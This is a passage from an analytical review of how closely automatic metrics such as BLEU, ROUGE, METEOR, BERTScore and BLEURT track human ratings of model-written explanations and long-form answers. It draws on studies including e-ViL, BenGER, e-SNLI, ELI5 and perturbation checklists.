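The uncertainty may be larger than this. The paper doesn't mark pooled correlations of 0.20 to 0.23 with clarity ratings as significant at the 5% level, although with 142 items any correlation above about 0.17 would normally be significant. Either the researchers used a stricter test or they calculated these correlations from fewer items.

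### Why the correlation depends on what needs explaining

*e-ViL* (2021) provides a much larger sample, with explanations from four AI systems that answered questions about images in three datasets. VQA-X has everyday questions, such as what a woman in a picture is doing. e-SNLI-VE is a version of e-SNLI with a photograph in place of the written premise. VCR has questions about scenes from films, which often require guessing what people feel or will do next.

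For each system and dataset, the researchers sampled 300 explanations of correct answers. Three annotators judged each explanation. They first answered the question themselves, then rated whether the explanation justified the answer as yes (1), weak yes (2/3), weak no (1/3) or no (0). The researchers discarded judgments from annotators who had answered the question wrongly, which left 3,566 explanations. Because the ratings measure whether an explanation justifies the answer, they are closer to measuring plausibility than ExBAN's are, but they don't measure faithfulness.

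| Metric | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.032 | 0.222 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 | 0.216 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 | 0.238 |
| METEOR | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.288 |
| BERTScore | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 | 0.293 |
| BLEURT | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 | 0.248 |

None of the BLEU or ROUGE correlations on VCR is statistically significant. BLEU-1's correlation is 0.032, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.09. The dataset has nearly 1,200 explanations, which makes this interval narrow enough to rule out all but a very weak correlation.

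The paper attributes the differences between datasets to the number of ways to explain the same thing. Many VQA-X explanations are easy to guess from the answer alone. If the answer is "surfing", the explanation is likely to mention a person, a wave and a surfboard, and a candidate that doesn't is probably wrong. One VCR question asks what would happen if one character gave another a bottle of wine. The answer is that the recipient would get drunk, and the human reference explanation is that he is sad and sad people tend to drink too much. Someone else might cite the empty glasses on the table or his reputation, and share almost no words with the reference.

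The other figures in the study fit this account. Annotators judged about 20% of explanations untrue to the image on VQA-X and 21% on the other two datasets, so errors about the image, which no reference-based metric can check, don't explain the drop in correlation. Noisier ratings on VCR can't fully explain it either. Noise shrinks every metric's correlation by the same proportion, because all the metrics are compared with the same ratings, but BERTScore keeps about a third of its correlation between VQA-X and VCR, while BLEU-1 keeps less than a tenth. This difference is expected if VCR explanations vary more in wording, because losing exact word matches lowers BLEU's correlation far more.

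METEOR ranks last for informativeness in ExBAN but almost first in *e-ViL*. Chance may explain part of this difference, since the interval around its 0.09 correlation in ExBAN reaches 0.25, but its formula probably explains more. ExBAN explanations average about 20 words and describe several arrows, which can be described in any order. METEOR deducts up to half the score when the matching words are scattered, so a complete description in a different order from the reference loses points, while a short fragment that matches in one run loses very few. For example, "The grass is getting wet" has a METEOR score of 0.20, while a full description of the same diagram, rated 7 for both qualities, has 0.15.

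Image explanations tend to be shorter (the human ones in e-SNLI-VE average about 13 words), which leaves less room for reordering. METEOR's matching of stems and synonyms can then help more than its word-order penalty hurts.

METEOR's results are equally unstable on other kinds of text, so its rank in one study is a poor guide to its rank in another. *BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021) compared metrics with human ratings on eleven datasets, none of them about explanations. METEOR correlated at 0.34 with the correctness of answers to open questions, but only at 0.05 for questions about images that required outside knowledge, where ROUGE-1 reached 0.19. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, METEOR again correlated surprisingly well with human ratings.

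### Whether embedding metrics do better

Clinciu and colleagues concluded that BERTScore and BLEURT correlate with human ratings better than overlap metrics do. Both lead when the diagrams are pooled, but the margin over BLEU-2 is too small to be sure of. They also wrote that the two came out ahead on all diagrams, but in their own figures BLEURT is below ROUGE-L on the alarm diagram and BERTScore is below BLEU-2 on the grass diagram.

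In *e-ViL*, BERTScore correlates better with human ratings than BLEU and ROUGE on each of the three datasets, which makes it a better default than BLEU-4 for explanations. This doesn't establish that embeddings are better than counting words, because METEOR also counts words and BERTScore's overall lead over it is only 0.005. BLEURT has the highest correlation of all ten metrics on e-SNLI-VE and the lowest on VQA-X.

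The results for other texts are similar. In Scialom and Hill's main comparison, the average correlation with correctness, weighting every dataset equally, is 0.42 for BLEURT, 0.41 for METEOR and ROUGE-1, 0.39 for BERTScore and 0.35 for BLEU. The averages printed in the paper are about a third as large, apparently because of a division error, but they rank the metrics the same way. On open question answering, ROUGE-1 reached 0.36 and BERTScore only 0.12. BLEU is the weakest overall, and much of the case for embedding metrics comes from using BLEU to represent all overlap metrics.

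Embedding metrics also differ widely in how well they correlate with human ratings. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) reports BERTScore for the same news summaries with two language models. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.15 with a version of BERT and 0.63 with the larger RoBERTa, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst metrics in ExBAN. If a paper reports BERTScore without naming the model, readers may not be able to tell whether the score is useful. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of translations from the ancient Greek physician Galen, BERTScore correlated with human scores at 0.75. BLEURT, which also builds on a language model, reached only 0.32, about the same as ROUGE-L.

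### What pooling does to the numbers

*e-ViL*'s overall correlations are higher than the averages of its correlations for the three separate datasets (0.293 versus 0.253 for BERTScore, and 0.222 versus 0.184 for BLEU-1). This can happen when one dataset has both higher ratings and higher metric scores than the others, even if the metric doesn't separate good explanations from bad ones within any dataset. All four systems did get their highest ratings on the same dataset, VQA-X.

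Pooling can also hide a correlation. *Large Language Models as Evaluators for Recommendation Explanations* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used about 2,500 explanations of film recommendations, mostly sentences that software had filled in from templates. The 39 people who received the recommendations rated each explanation for persuasiveness, transparency, accuracy and satisfaction. They had also written their own explanation of why each film was recommended, which served as the reference.

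Across the whole dataset, BLEU-4's average correlation with the four ratings was −0.02. Within each user's ratings it was 0.06, and among explanations of the same film for the same user it was 0.11. According to the paper, some users' references contain more common word combinations than others, which inflates the score of every explanation scored against them. Explanations of the same film for the same user share a reference, so comparing them removes that difference. The 0.11 is therefore the relevant figure for a developer choosing between explanations of the same recommendation, although it is still very low.

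ROUGE-1 did a little better, with correlations of 0.12 over the whole dataset and 0.15 within the same user and film. The correlations for human annotators were also low. Two outside annotators rated the same explanations, and the average of their ratings correlated with the users' own at 0.19 and 0.17, respectively. The annotators were clearly better than ROUGE-1 at predicting transparency (whether the user understood why the film was recommended). For satisfaction, within the same user and film, ROUGE-1 had a slightly higher correlation than the annotators, at 0.16 compared with 0.13.

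Ratings of this kind depend on the user's personal taste, which other people can't judge well. This partly explains the low correlations in this study. The ExBAN and *e-ViL* ratings are less personal because their raters judged whether a text described a diagram or justified an answer.

### German law exams, where BLEU does well

A legal benchmark gives much higher correlations for overlap metrics. In *BenGER* (2026), Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues tested language models on German law exams, in which candidates read the facts of a case and write a legal opinion. For each issue, the opinion must state a rule, define its elements, apply them to the facts and draw a conclusion. To check their automatic grading, the researchers selected three solutions to each of 15 cases: one by a person working without AI, one by a person working with it, and one by a language model. Three reviewers graded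 all 45 solutions out of 100 without knowing their origin.

The table shows Pearson correlations with the reviewers' mean grade and, in brackets, the number of solutions. MoverScore is another embedding metric. Sentence embeddings represent a whole solution as one list of numbers.

| Metric | Written by people | Written by models | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.70 (30) | 0.70 (15) | 0.70 (45) |
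| ROUGE | 0.67 (30) | 0.68 (15) | 0.68 (45) |
| METEOR | 0.71 (30) | 0.78 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| BERTScore | – | 0.59 (15) | 0.59 (15) |
| MoverScore | 0.87 (7) | 0.85 (15) | 0.85 (22) |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.53 (7) | −0.01 (15) | 0.32 (22) |

BLEU's correlation of 0.70 is more than twice the 0.32 for sentence embeddings, but the two figures cover different sets of solutions. On the 15 model-written solutions, which all six metrics scored, MoverScore did best and sentence embeddings worst. The result therefore doesn't show that overlap metrics are better than embeddings, only that overlap can track expert grades closely. Even with only 45 solutions, the 95% interval around BLEU's correlation (about 0.51 to 0.82) is entirely above its overall correlation in *e-ViL*.

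Part of the reason is that the reviewers' rubric and the metrics both compared solutions with a reference solution. Nagl and colleagues point out that we should expect some correlation from any valid grader under these conditions. By contrast, the raters in ExBAN had only a diagram and a short story about it to work from. Those in *e-ViL* rated both the human explanation and the system's, but they didn't know which was which and weren't asked to compare them.

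The form of the texts matters too. German exam solutions follow a fixed structure and cite statutes in a standard format, so a good solution has to share many phrases with the reference. A missing citation may well mean that the writer overlooked the rule. Explaining why two sentences contradict each other doesn't require such specific wording.

Length also contributes to the correlation with human ratings. Over the 15 cases, the weakest language model averaged 691 words, and the three strongest averaged between about 1,350 and 2,190. A short solution leaves issues out, and it also loses points under BLEU's brevity penalty and any metric that measures recall. When Nagl and colleagues controlled for length, the overlap metrics' correlations weakened but did not disappear.

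Finally, the 30 human solutions include some that people wrote with AI, which the reviewers rated about 14 points higher on average than the rest. If AI help also made the wording more like the reference, BLEU's correlation with the ratings could be higher because BLEU separates the two groups. Results from a larger set, graded by a language model, suggest that this may have happened. BLEU correlated with the model's grades at 0.35 among 65 solutions written without AI and at 0.27 among 155 written with it. The switch from human reviewers to a model probably accounts for some of the drop, because the model tended to give high-overlap solutions lower grades than the reviewers did.

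The benchmark also has 531 short questions that call for a yes or no and a brief legal reason. The answers average roughly 50 to 170 words, depending on the system, so they are the closest thing in *BenGER* to ordinary free-text explanations. Across 6,365 of them, BLEU's correlation with the model's grades was 0.13, compared with 0.58 for the language models' solutions to the 15 long cases. ROUGE's correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.25, and BERTScore's from 0.48 to 0.26. The short answers were graded with a different rubric, so length and form may not explain the whole drop. But the high correlations on the long cases clearly don't extend to legal reasoning in general.

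### When overlap tracks ratings

Overlap is informative when wording is evidence of quality, which is most likely when there is little choice about what a good text should mention. Radiology reports are an example, because the scan largely determines what they should mention. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated with clinicians' preference rankings at 0.53 to 0.56 (with the sign reversed, since rank 1 is best). The correlation with ratings of factual consistency was lower, at 0.43 to 0.45.

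Scialom and Hill similarly propose that metrics for text generation do worse as the range of acceptable answers widens and as judging them takes more outside knowledge. ROUGE-1 correlated with correctness at 0.64 for sentences generated from database entries, where the entries determine the content, but at only 0.19 for questions about images that need outside knowledge. Translation is an exception to the pattern. It should be one of the easiest cases, yet the correlations on their translation data were between 0.16 and 0.23.

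A specialised subject does not by itself make automatic metrics match human ratings, because a wrong argument can use the same technical terms as a right one. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared automatic metrics with experts' scores for the medical reasoning of several models. BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BLEURT and BERTScore had correlations between −0.17 and 0.45. A language model that graded the same reasoning with a reference reached 0.68 to 0.87, so the metrics' lower correlations were not simply due to noise in the experts' scores.

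Metrics can correlate better with human judgments when they have many references. On one dataset of image captions with 50 references per image, Scialom and Hill found that BLEU's correlation rose from 0.30 with one reference to 0.50 with all of them. BERTScore's rose less, from 0.44 to 0.53, perhaps because it already matches some alternative wordings. Few explanation datasets have close to 50 references per item.

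The range of quality in the sample also affects the result, even if nothing about the metric changes. If a sample has a correlation of r, and a second sample has only a fraction u of its spread in quality, the expected correlation in the second is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Halving the spread (u = 0.5) lowers a correlation of 0.70 to about 0.44. This figure is approximate because the formula assumes a straight-line relation with the same amount of scatter throughout. In the Galen translations, two passages went catastrophically wrong, and their human scores averaged 56.7 points below the rest, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Among the good translations, some with human scores above 95 out of 100 had a BLEU below 20. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* warns that the strength of a correlation depends closely on the spread, which evaluators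 seldom know in advance.

ExBAN's filter helps the metrics for the same reason, since removing middling explanations leaves a wider spread of quality. Newer systems that rarely write garbled or irrelevant explanations would have the opposite effect. Oliva and colleagues cite research from 2017 in which overlap metrics could identify poor systems but did poorly at separating medium-quality output from good.

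Even a real correlation may be too weak for judging a single text. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) found that the median BLEU of code review comments rose with the human score, but the ranges overlapped so much that one could hardly infer a comment's human score from its BLEU. The same is true of explanations. By the bell-curve calculation, if two ExBAN explanations were picked at random, BLEURT would agree with the raters about which is more informative around 63% of the time, and BLEU-4 around 54%. For the film scenes in VCR, BLEU-1 would agree with the raters 51% of the time.

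## Whether higher-scoring systems explain better

A metric that often scores the worse of two explanations higher can still rank two systems correctly, because errors on single items partly cancel in an average. Most papers that report BLEU or BERTScore for explanations rely on this when they conclude that the system with the higher average explains better. Few researchers have tested that conclusion by having people rate the same systems. Their results support it in some comparisons, mostly between models of very different strength, and contradict it in others, most clearly when a model is compared with a human writer.

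### Three models and the annotators

In 2018, Camburu and colleagues trained three recurrent neural networks to explain e-SNLI items. Such networks process a sentence one word at a time, and later designs have largely replaced them. The label-first model predicted a label and then generated an explanation for it. The explanation-first model generated an explanation, from which a separate network predicted the label. The attention model was also explanation-first, but at each step it could draw on individual words of the premise and hypothesis.

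The researchers graded explanations of the first 100 test items by hand. They gave partial credit, so an explanation with two of three required arguments scored two thirds.

| Writer | BLEU | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label-first model | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explanation-first model | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| Attention model | 27.58 | 64.27% |
| People | 22.51 | about 90% |

The human percentage comes from a separate sample of 1,000 explanations in the dataset, where the same grading scheme gave an error rate of 9.62%. The label-first model's percentage covers only the 80 items it labelled correctly, since it couldn't correctly explain a wrong label. The paper is less clear about whether the other two percentages have the same restriction. The models rank in the same order either way, because counting all 100 items would only lower the label-first model's percentage, to about 28%.

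BLEU ranks the three models in the right order, and its correlation with their correctness is 0.98, though three systems are too few to prove much. One would also expect BLEU to work in this comparison, because the models had similar designs and learned from the same explanations. Camburu and colleagues chose the final version of the label-first model by how well it predicted labels, and of the other two by how well they predicted the annotators' explanations. A model that has learned the explanations better should match their wording more often and make more sense.

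A straight line through the three models' scores predicts that a writer with the human BLEU of 22.51 would get about 37% of explanations right, but people got about 90%. The label-first model had about the same BLEU as the annotators, yet almost two thirds of its explanations were wrong. A wrong explanation can also differ from a correct one by a single word, as in a 20-word example from the explanation-first model that Camburu and colleagues describe.

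### A model that outscored people

Two years later, Narang and colleagues compared explanations from WT5-11B with human-written ones on e-SNLI and on CoS-E, the collection of commonsense questions with many bad reference explanations. WT5-11B is a language model with 11 billion parameters, trained on a large amount of web text and then on explanations. For each dataset, crowd workers judged whether each of 100 explanations from the model and 100 from the dataset supported the answer. Five workers judged each explanation, and the majority vote determined its rating.

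| Dataset | Writer | BLEU | Rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | People | 22.5 | 78% |
| e-SNLI | WT5-11B | 33.7 | 90% |
| CoS-E | People | 0.51 | 16% |
| CoS-E | WT5-11B | 5.17 | 30% |

On both datasets, BLEU and the raters favoured the model's explanations over the human ones. If the two sets were equally good, a rating difference as large as the one on each dataset would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, according to a simple test that treats them as separate samples. A later recalculation lowered the model's e-SNLI BLEU score from 33.7 to 29.01, still well above the human score. These results seem to support BLEU, but that depends on what the human scores represent.

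On CoS-E, the two human figures describe different texts. The BLEU of 0.51 is for explanations that Narang and colleagues wrote themselves and scored against the dataset's. The 16% comes from raters judging the dataset's own explanations. Nobody rated the researchers' explanations, so the table doesn't show how good a set of explanations with a BLEU of 0.51 can be. They could have been excellent, since even a sensible explanation scores close to zero against a reference like "health complications" for a question about printers.

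Narang and colleagues thought WT5-11B's higher BLEU scores were more likely to come from picking up "spurious characteristics" of the dataset's explanations, such as habits of phrasing unrelated to the reasons, than from explaining better. Another of their experiments fits this view. With only 100 explanations left in the e-SNLI training data, WT5-11B still beat the 27.6 BLEU of the 2018 attention model, which had trained on the full set. On CoS-E, cutting the explanations to about 100 hardly changed BLEU. A hundred examples are enough to teach a capable model how annotators usually phrase things, but probably not how to reason about everyday scenes. However, the model must have learned most of that reasoning beforehand, and better reasoning may also have raised its BLEU, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

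In MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, explanations are sentences marked in a passage, not free text, and the score is the F1 of their overlap with the annotators' selections. WT5-11B matched the annotators much more closely than the researchers did, scoring 76.9 against their 51.8. Yet raters accepted about the same share of the model's selections (50%) as of the annotators' own (51%).

### Large gaps in BLEU and small gaps in ratings

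The most direct test of how well BLEU and BLEURT rank explanation systems is a 2021 user study by Schuff and colleagues. They took explanations from seven models, along with the human explanations in e-SNLI, for 100 test items, half of which needed a lot of outside knowledge and half little. Crowd workers judged whether the label was correct, whether the explanation was correct, whether it was grammatical, and whether it included the commonsense knowledge the item required. With five ratings per item, each of the eight sets of explanations received 500 ratings on each question. The researchers discarded the 31% of responses that workers had finished in under five minutes.

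Four of the models were versions of one network that differed in their outside knowledge. One had none, one used statements from the commonsense model COMET, one used word relations from the ConceptNet database, and one used both. The other three generated explanations with pre-trained language models. One used GPT-2, one was an ensemble in which several models voted on the label and GPT-2 generated the explanation, and one used WT5-11B.

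| System | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Network with COMET | 18.84 | −0.822 |
| Network with both sources | 19.66 | −0.809 |
| Network with no added knowledge | 19.71 | −0.820 |
| Network with ConceptNet | 20.1 | −0.799 |
| GPT-2 | 26.90 | −0.577 |
| Ensemble with GPT-2 | 27.09 | −0.577 |
| WT5-11B | 29.01 | −0.511 |

The widest gap in automatic scores is between WT5-11B and the network with COMET, at 10.17 points of BLEU and 0.31 of BLEURT. Their human ratings did not differ significantly on any of the four questions. Schuff and colleagues concluded that there was "an alarming disconnect" between automatic scores and human ratings.

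Their own results support BLEU more than that. Two pairs of systems differed significantly in explanation correctness. The ensemble did better than the network with no added knowledge and the network with both sources, and its BLEU is higher than theirs by 7.38 and 7.43 points. Each of the three language-model systems leads each of the four networks by at least 6.8 points of BLEU. Across these twelve pairs, raters significantly favored the higher-BLEU system in two and the lower-BLEU system in none.

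The other ten pairs are inconclusive, which is not the same as equal. Suppose people judge about 70% of a typical system's explanations to be correct. With 500 independent ratings per system, the standard error of the difference between two systems is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.029

Eight sets of explanations make 28 pairs, and after correcting for that many comparisons, a difference must be about three standard errors, or nearly nine percentage points, to be statistically significant. By this rough calculation, the study would usually have failed to detect a real difference of five points. The study rules out only the idea that ten points of BLEU guarantee a large, obvious improvement. Smaller gains in BLEU, such as the 1.8 points in the 2026 paper on sentiment in social media posts, are even weaker evidence that anyone would notice a difference.

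One item from the study shows how one explanation can score much higher on BLEU than another without readers preferring it. In the premise, a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by. In the hypothesis, he performs a mime act while angry people glare at him. The human explanation lists both differences in one long sentence. WT5-11B wrote that the man could not be "playing the accordion and performing a mime act" at once. GPT-2 wrote, "Happy people are not angry people." Both give a sound reason for the contradiction. WT5-11B's sentence scores higher on BLEU because it shares two three-word phrases with the human explanation, "playing the accordion" and "a mime act", while GPT-2's shares none.

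The human explanations used as references for scoring the systems ranked in the lower half on all four questions, though the difference from each model was not significant. Together with the ratings of WT5-11B a year earlier, this suggests that by 2020 crowd workers already found the best models' explanations about as good as those of e-SNLI's annotators. Once models reach that level, greater similarity to the annotators' explanations is no longer clearly an improvement.

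### When developers aim for the score

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people start to target it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) applies this rule to explanations. A score may agree with human ratings of the systems that exist when it is first checked. Developers then build new systems to raise the score, and the original check is little evidence that the score agrees with human ratings of those.

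Choosing systems by score can overstate their quality even when no one exploits the metric. Suppose that a score and human ratings both follow a bell curve across systems, with a correlation of 0.5. If a developer builds ten systems and keeps the one with the highest score, it will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in score, but only 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 above it in quality. Half of the apparent gain is luck or has some other cause, such as a closer match to the annotators' style. Repeated selection also leaves systems with similar quality, and this narrower spread lowers the correlation.

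Schuff and colleagues looked for such a decline in the public ranking for HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Systems explain their answers by selecting sentences from the articles. The ranking uses joint F1, which combines how much the answer overlaps with the correct one and how much the selected sentences overlap with those the annotators chose. The study didn't test BLEU or any other metric for free text.

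The researchers had 75 crowd workers rate 15 sets of answers and explanations. Ten sets came from real entries in the ranking, and five were artificial extremes, such as correct answers paired with random sentences. Each set was rated by five workers, each of whom saw 25 questions. They judged, among other things, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the model had reached it. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. Answer scores correlated closely with how correct people thought the answers were, but no explanation score correlated as closely with any human rating.

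Schuff and colleagues computed the correlation between joint F1 and the ratings for entries within a moving 12-month window. It fell from moderately positive to low, and for some ratings it became negative. Goodhart's rule predicts this decline, but the evidence is thin because the ten entries are spread over several years, leaving only a few in each window. With four systems, for instance, there are six pairs to order, and reversing one pair changes the correlation they used (Kendall's τ) by about 0.33. The later entries may also have been closer in quality, which would lower the correlation even if nobody had tuned a system to the metric.

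None of the studies discussed here reports the same test over time for BLEU or BERTScore on free-text explanations, but the same result could plausibly occur. Training a model to reproduce annotators' explanations rewards it for matching their phrasing as well as their reasons, and choosing between trained models by BLEU rewards matching the phrasing again.

### Systems that never trained on the references

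All the e-SNLI models above were trained on the annotators' explanations, whereas developers now often prompt a general-purpose language model to explain its answers. Such a model seldom writes the garbled sentences that BLEU could detect in 2018, and it has not been trained to phrase things as a particular group of annotators does. Its explanations are often longer and contain details that a crowd worker paid by the item would have left out.

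In *MCERF*, Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) test systems that check parts of a student-built racing car against a 140-page rulebook. Each question shows a drawing or a test result, names a rule, and asks for an explanation and a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers report the verdict's accuracy and compare the explanation with a human-written one using BLEU-2, ROUGE-L and sentence-embedding similarity. The table shows five of their twelve systems, with one pair of columns for questions about dimensions and another for questions about performance. "Simple search" is an earlier method of finding relevant passages in the rulebook, and MCERF is their improved method.

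| System | Dimensions: accuracy | BLEU-2 | Performance: accuracy | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0, simple search | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o, whole rulebook | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, simple search | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o, MCERF | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini, MCERF with image descriptions | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues report that overlap scores showed the opposite trend to accuracy in their study. Gemini 1.0 had the highest BLEU-2 on performance questions and tied for the highest on dimension questions, but barely half of its verdicts on the dimension questions were right. GPT-5-mini with image descriptions was right on 82% of the same questions, with a much lower BLEU-2. The researchers attribute the opposite trend to correct, detailed explanations that differed from the references in structure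 and terminology. Gemini's explanations were closer to the references in length and wording, but sometimes lacked technical detail or reached the wrong verdict.

The trend has exceptions, such as GPT-4o with the whole rulebook, which is near the top on both accuracy and BLEU-2. The correlation between BLEU-2 and accuracy, calculated from the published figures for all twelve systems, is 0.46 for dimensions and 0.25 for performance, but with so few systems neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The correlations for ROUGE-L are similar, at 0.49 and 0.21. Sentence-embedding similarity correlates much more strongly with accuracy, at 0.76 and 0.73, but much of that correlation comes from the difference between weak older systems and the rest. Among the five MCERF systems, the two with the most accurate verdicts on dimensions have embedding similarities of 0.68 and 0.74, and the two least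 accurate have 0.72 and 0.74.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of explanation quality. A system can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and nobody rated the explanations. Nearly all the accuracies on performance questions are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a set of about 16 questions, where each answer changes accuracy by about six percentage points. The study is good evidence that the best match in wording can come from a system that is often wrong, but it doesn't establish that better systems generally score lower.

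### Long answers to everyday questions

Researchers have compared metrics with human preferences more thoroughly for long answers than for explanations of labels. The best-known source of questions is ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask questions such as how jellyfish function without a brain. The answers explain facts about the world rather than a system's decisions, so the evidence is indirect. But these paragraph-length answers are similar in form to what current models write when someone asks them why.

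In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that ranked first on the public ELI5 leaderboard, then investigated what its ROUGE-L score meant. They compared its score with those of human answers, two earlier systems (RAG and BART + DPR) and two tricks that don't answer the question.

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| A random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
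| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| The human answer closest to another human answer | 26.2 |

RAG scores no higher than the random answer, which represents chance. A copy of the question scores higher than both earlier systems because it repeats the names of the things that any answer has to mention, and because longer texts score higher on this dataset. The best-matching human answer scores only 10 points above chance.

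The new system scored higher on ROUGE-L than the longest human answer. When Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers both answers, the volunteers preferred the human one in 68% of comparisons and the system's in 14%, and the rest were ties. Volunteers said that both answers were often fluent, but that one eventually wandered off topic. The human answers were at some disadvantage in the scoring, because people on the forum can read earlier replies and may try to add something different. That can explain their low ROUGE-L, but it also means that human answers score lower for being informative.

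ROUGE-L did match human judgments in another comparison from the same study. The researchers replaced the relevant Wikipedia passages that the system was meant to use with random ones. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.42 to 24.20, and volunteers only slightly preferred the answers written with relevant passages (40% to 33%). The two versions of the system differed only in the passages, so there were no differences in style or length to distort the scores.

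Those results came from 2021 models, and the human advantage soon disappeared. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose between two answers and justify their choice. On average across the fields, the specialists preferred answers from a version of GPT-3 to highly rated human answers 61.8% of the time. The rate was 90% in economics and law, and 24.4% in history, where the human answers were longest.

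The metrics predicted these choices poorly. On 109 pairs, ROUGE matched the specialist's choice 58% of the time, BERTScore 57% and BLEURT 62%. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the 95% interval for ROUGE runs from about 49% to 67%. Always choosing the longer answer matched the specialist's choice 68% of the time on a slightly larger set, and two specialists agreed with each other 80% of the time. The specialists' justifications most often mentioned factual accuracy and also gave weight to completeness, neither of which depends much on particular wording. One specialist preferred an answer about baldness that covered hormones and environmental causes to one that offered a single theory.

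Xu and colleagues also applied the metrics to the preferences that Krishna and colleagues had collected. On 419 pairs of one human and one system answer, ROUGE gave the preferred answer the higher score 43% of the time, BERTScore 46% and BLEURT 42%. All three did worse than guessing, and always choosing the human answer would have been right 81% of the time. Replacing word overlap with embeddings (BERTScore) or a model trained on translation ratings (BLEURT) therefore did not fix the problem BLEU had on e-SNLI, where a weak model scored as well as the people who wrote the references.

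A larger collection gives similar results for answers of nearly equal quality. For *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024) had experts compare pairs of answers using a reference, with ties allowed. On 6,130 comparisons in English, ROUGE matched the experts' verdict 55.5% of the time and BERTScore 54.1%, compared with 73.3% for a separate group of people with doctorates. Choosing the longer answer matched only 42.8% of the time, so length was not as useful here as in the study of specialists. Part of the gap between metrics and people comes from the ties. The researchers rounded metric scores to three decimals, and two different answers almost never have the same score to that precision, so the metrics get nearly every tie wrong. But the experts judged answers by how well they covered the reference, which should have favoured both metrics.

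How well a metric ranks systems also depends on the questions. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected answers from seven language models and had people rate them for correctness and informativeness. On WikiEval, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia pages, ROUGE-L and BERTScore both correlated with the ratings at about 0.56. On ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, the correlations were −0.08 for ROUGE-L and −0.24 for BERTScore. About 31% of the ANTIQUE answers respond to questions that ask for a reason, so ANTIQUE is closer to free-text explanations than WikiEval is.

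The negative figures come from differences between the models. Within a single model's answers, the average correlation with the ratings on ANTIQUE is 0.02 for BERTScore and 0.06 for ROUGE-L. BERTScore's correlation falls to −0.24 only in the overall figure, which appears to pool all seven models. A metric that is unrelated to quality within each model but negatively related to it overall must tend to give lower scores to the models with higher ratings. Averaging over many answers can't correct this systematic error, because it removes only random errors.

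Length is a likely cause. Xian and colleagues found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers got longer, while people's ratings on ANTIQUE tended to rise. On ELI5, longer answers had scored higher on ROUGE-L, probably because the references there are also long, and extra words lower the score mainly once an answer is longer than its reference. Cutting a model's answers to ANTIQUE questions down to the length of the references would probably raise its BERTScore and lower its ratings.

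## Tests that change the meaning and keep most of the words

When a metric and a human rater disagree about two answers, it is hard to tell why, because the answers usually differ in length, style, detail and correctness all at once. A perturbation test removes most of these differences by changing one thing in a text and scoring both versions. The change might insert "not", replace a number, swap cause and effect, or shuffle the words. If the change makes the text wrong, a valid score should fall, and by more than it does for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

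### Changing one thing at a time

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, designed 34 edits for six kinds of text, including translations, summaries and image captions. One edit turns "It will rain on Monday" into "It will not rain on Monday". Some edits are harmless on purpose, such as replacing "delicious" with "tasty" or "2 hours" with "two hours", and these should leave the score alone. Fifteen annotators rated from 0 to 10 how much each kind of edit damages a text. With h for the human score and f for the metric's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between people and metric is

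s = [h(edited) − h(original)] − [f(edited) − f(original)]

Suppose people lower their score by 0.8 for a negation and the metric's score falls from 1 to 0.95. Then s = −0.8 + 0.05 = −0.75, so the metric's score falls far too little. If s is 0, both scores fell by the same amount.

BERTScore and BLEURT were among the metrics that correlated best with human ratings in the same study. But when an edit to a translation added a negation, swapped in an antonym, or changed a name or number, their scores fell much less than people thought they should. Both can be true because a metric that responds only to clumsy writing can still correlate with the ratings if the systems that write clumsily also get facts wrong. The edited sentence about rain is as fluent as the original, so only the change in meaning can lower its score.

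A weakness of the test is that it shows how a metric scores an error, but not how often systems make that error. If the systems being compared never get a negation wrong, a metric that misses negations does little harm to the comparison.

### How large a fall has to be

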